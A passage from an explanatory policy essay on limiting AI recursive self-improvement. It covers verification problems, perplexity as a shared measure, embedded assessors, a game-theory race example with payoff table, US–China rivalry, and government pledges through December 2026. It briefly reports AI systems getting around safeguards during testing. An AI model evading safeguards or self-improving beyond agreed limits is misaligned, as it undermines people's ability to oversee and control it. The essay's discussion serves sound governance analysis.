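Counting chips also does not show what they are used for. A data centre can serve customers in the afternoon and run automated research at night. Outsiders can see the models a company releases, how those models score and roughly how much hardware the company has. They cannot see which model wrote the training code, how many rounds an experiment ran for, or who approved the result, so they could not check most of the five limits. They may also see less of the models in future. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, researchers guessed that companies' best internal models were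 only one release ahead of the public ones, but Tom Davidson of Forethought suggested companies might start keeping their best models private once those models drove most of their progress.

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed a common measure of capability. According to Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he urged rival companies to compare their models by perplexity and agree on shared limits. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

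perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a lower number is better. The calculation is cheap and hard to dispute if every company uses the same unpublished text and counts words in the same way. But perplexity mainly reflects the first stage of training. A better scaffold can greatly improve an agent without changing the perplexity of the model inside it, so a limit based on this measure alone would miss much of what small self-improvement experiments have achieved.

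Inspectors inside the companies could see far more. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes an arrangement, begun in November, that gives four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, a secure place to work on the company's premises. The arrangement has rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors are examining alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Checking compliance with a limit on RSI would be a different job, requiring access to records of experiments and the power to report a violation.

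Salvaggio describes METR as an independent organisation with close ties to the industry it monitors, and Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's public assessment. Secrecy would be less of a problem for checking a limit than for studying the speed of progress, because an inspector who had seen everything could publish whether the company had kept to the limit without revealing its methods. The public would have to trust the inspector, which is a good reason for a government or an international body to choose who does the job.

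If nobody can verify software, governments may instead restrict things they can see. Fist and Khan cite a recently proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also every other use of AI. A narrower limit needs better verification tools, which Fist and Khan want the US government to help develop now.

### Rivals who do not trust each other

A company may think a limit is wise and still break it because it expects its rivals to break it. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) uses game theory to study how to decide whether to start RSI when another party faces the same choice. He also argues that people lack even a clear framework for thinking about how RSI is likely to turn out.

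An example with invented numbers shows why that matters. Two companies each decide whether to start full RSI or wait. If both wait, each gets a benefit of 6. If only one starts and there is no catastrophe, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both start and there is no catastrophe, each gets 5. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing. In the low-risk case, the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if one company starts and 20% if both do. In the high-risk case, the chances are 50% and 60%.

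| Expected benefit | Low risk, rival waits | Low risk, rival starts | High risk, rival waits | High risk, rival starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 6 | 1.8 | 6 | 1 |
| Start | 9 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

When the risk is low, each company does better by starting, whatever the other does. Both therefore start, and each gets 4 instead of the 6 it would get if both waited. Promises are useless here, so an agreement needs penalties. Starting alone is worth 3 more than waiting, so if inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to be more than 6. When the risk is high, a company prefers to wait as long as it is sure its rival is waiting too, so good verification might be enough by itself.

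Whether a limit holds depends partly on how dangerous the companies believe RSI to be, because a company that thinks the risk is small will be hard to hold to any agreement. Fist and Khan report that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies have signed a letter asking the government to support an international effort to make pacing possible, and OpenAI and Anthropic both posted messages supporting it. This suggests that many people inside the companies think they are in something like the high-risk case, or would at least accept a limit that bound everyone.

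The same problem arises between the United States and China, with no government above them to impose a penalty. Ban RSI replies that somebody has to move first. It adds that China could easily steal American progress, citing a small startup that it says got into Anthropic's internal messages in only 12 hours. eSecurity Planet reported in October that Anthropic had confirmed a limited intrusion but said it had not exposed model weights or source code. If theft is as easy as the campaign believes, the United States gains less by racing ahead, since China would soon have the results. But China could also build on stolen methods while American companies held back.

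Fist and Khan want the United States to extend its lead so that it has more time to manage the risks. A reader of their essay asked how this fitted with slowing down. The two can be compatible if the United States extends its lead by keeping chips or secrets from China, but not if it does so through faster self-improvement at home. But holding China back also gives it less reason to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories.

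### Promises and laws

By December 2026, many governments had called for control of AI, but none of the statements or measures described here included a binding limit on the size of self-improvement experiments.

On 21 September a group of heads of state issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They warned that fast-developing frontier models pose serious risks unless they are properly managed, and pointed to systems that had got around safeguards during testing. Two days later the heads of major AI companies asked the United Nations for regulation, as AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported. Campaigners asked for more specific measures. Brakel responded to the heads of state by demanding immediate limits on RSI, and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued with two other organisations during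 the UN General Assembly, also urged countries to limit it.

Britain has come closer to addressing RSI directly. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned of a possible tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. A limit on RSI would need oversight and independent checks, but the compact is still a proposal. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated that international principles should come before a British law.

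The United States has relied mainly on voluntary commitments. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Reuters and Bloomberg reported in November that President Trump has said he does not mind guardrails but opposes "any form of robust regulation". He and President Xi discussed AI that month in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account said AI should stay under human control. Neither phrase makes clear whether a company may let AI design its successor if a person signs off at the end.

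OpenAI's promise to hold off on full RSI until it is safe leaves similar room for interpretation. Writing for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) said that present AI-assisted research is not RSI. On that definition, OpenAI could keep its promise while automating nearly everything under human supervision. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, goes further in one respect by calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would apply to the result of self-improvement, whatever the method, but someone would have to measure that result before it was too late to stop.

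State law gives some of these promises legal force. California's SB 53, which OpenAI says it supported, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Each developer still writes its own framework and can revise it. The fines are also tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so they would do little to stop a company that thought it was about to win the race. Chris Lehane acknowledged that frontier companies largely set their own rules and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements, including common measures of progress towards RSI.

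An international agreement would take longer. Britain's G20 presidency lasts through 2027, and Pachocki has warned that AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in training as early as that year.
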